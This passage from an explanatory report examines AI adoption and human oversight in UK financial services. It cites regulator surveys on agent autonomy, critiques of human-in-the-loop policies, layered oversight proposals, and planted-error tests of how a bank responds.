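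The two regulators published a new survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35%. The regulators caution against direct comparisons because the survey's respondents and scope changed. But if firms still understand suppliers' models less well than their own, that weaker understanding may now affect a larger share of highly material systems.

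Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents of some kind, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. (The 2% figure in the 2024 survey was the share of AI uses, not of firms, with fully autonomous decisions.) No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. For now, most of these firms seem to manage agents mainly by limiting what they can do.

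According to DIGIT, 94% of the full-survey firms had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Nearly all of them would therefore pass an assessment that only required a policy. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives firms examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its AI testing schemes.

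Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that explainability is the top AI issue firms raise with their regulators, citing the 2025 results of a survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the accounting firm EY. Firms may raise it because they find their models hard to understand, or because they find the regulators' expectations hard to meet.

### Whether oversight excuses faulty systems

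Requiring human oversight could make matters worse if overseers miss most errors. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight asked of them, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks the results. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which overseers are made responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

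How much harm weak oversight does depends on what would happen without the overseers. If the regulator would otherwise have banned the mortgage model, weak oversight has let a harmful system into use. If the bank would have used the model anyway, catching 40% of its errors may be better than catching none. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm. The planted-error trial would then come before the system goes live, when the agency can still decide against using it.

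Financial regulators have also questioned relying on a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that human checks on individual outputs are inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. The officials want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before adopting the technology.

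Some people in the industry agree that the old methods are becoming harder to rely on. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that as generative and agentic AI spread, firms couldn't keep validating models by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Members of a forum the Bank convenes made a similar point about keeping a human in the loop, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February.

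The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that a workshop group in the same forum had defined explainability by outcomes, namely whether people understand how decisions are made and whether the system behaves as intended. The group's case study used human review, adversarial testing and auditable records. These outcomes are easier to test than whether anyone understands a model's inner workings. However, a system can behave as a bank intended and still give a refused applicant no reason for the decision.

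The Financial Stability Board's sound practices are also not limited to a human in the loop. According to the law firm Freshfields, they describe six forms of oversight, including approving every decision and reviewing only exceptions. Firms should choose among them based on factors such as the system's risk, autonomy and explainability.

Gaube and colleagues propose that institutions divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects errors in a single patient's report, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules and can order retraining. A bank could divide oversight similarly among its credit officers, model team and compliance department. The model team could spot patterns across many files that an officer seeing one file at a time might miss.

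This is a good answer to the part of Green's objection about individual overseers, because it no longer depends on one person catching everything. But an institution can name a senior manager and write a policy without taking responsibility in practice. The planted-fault test helps here because it measures how the whole bank responds. In the example, 372 of the 400 minutes passed before anyone pressed the button, which could happen even if no employee did anything wrong. The analyst may have had no alert to look at, and the manager may have been in a meeting.
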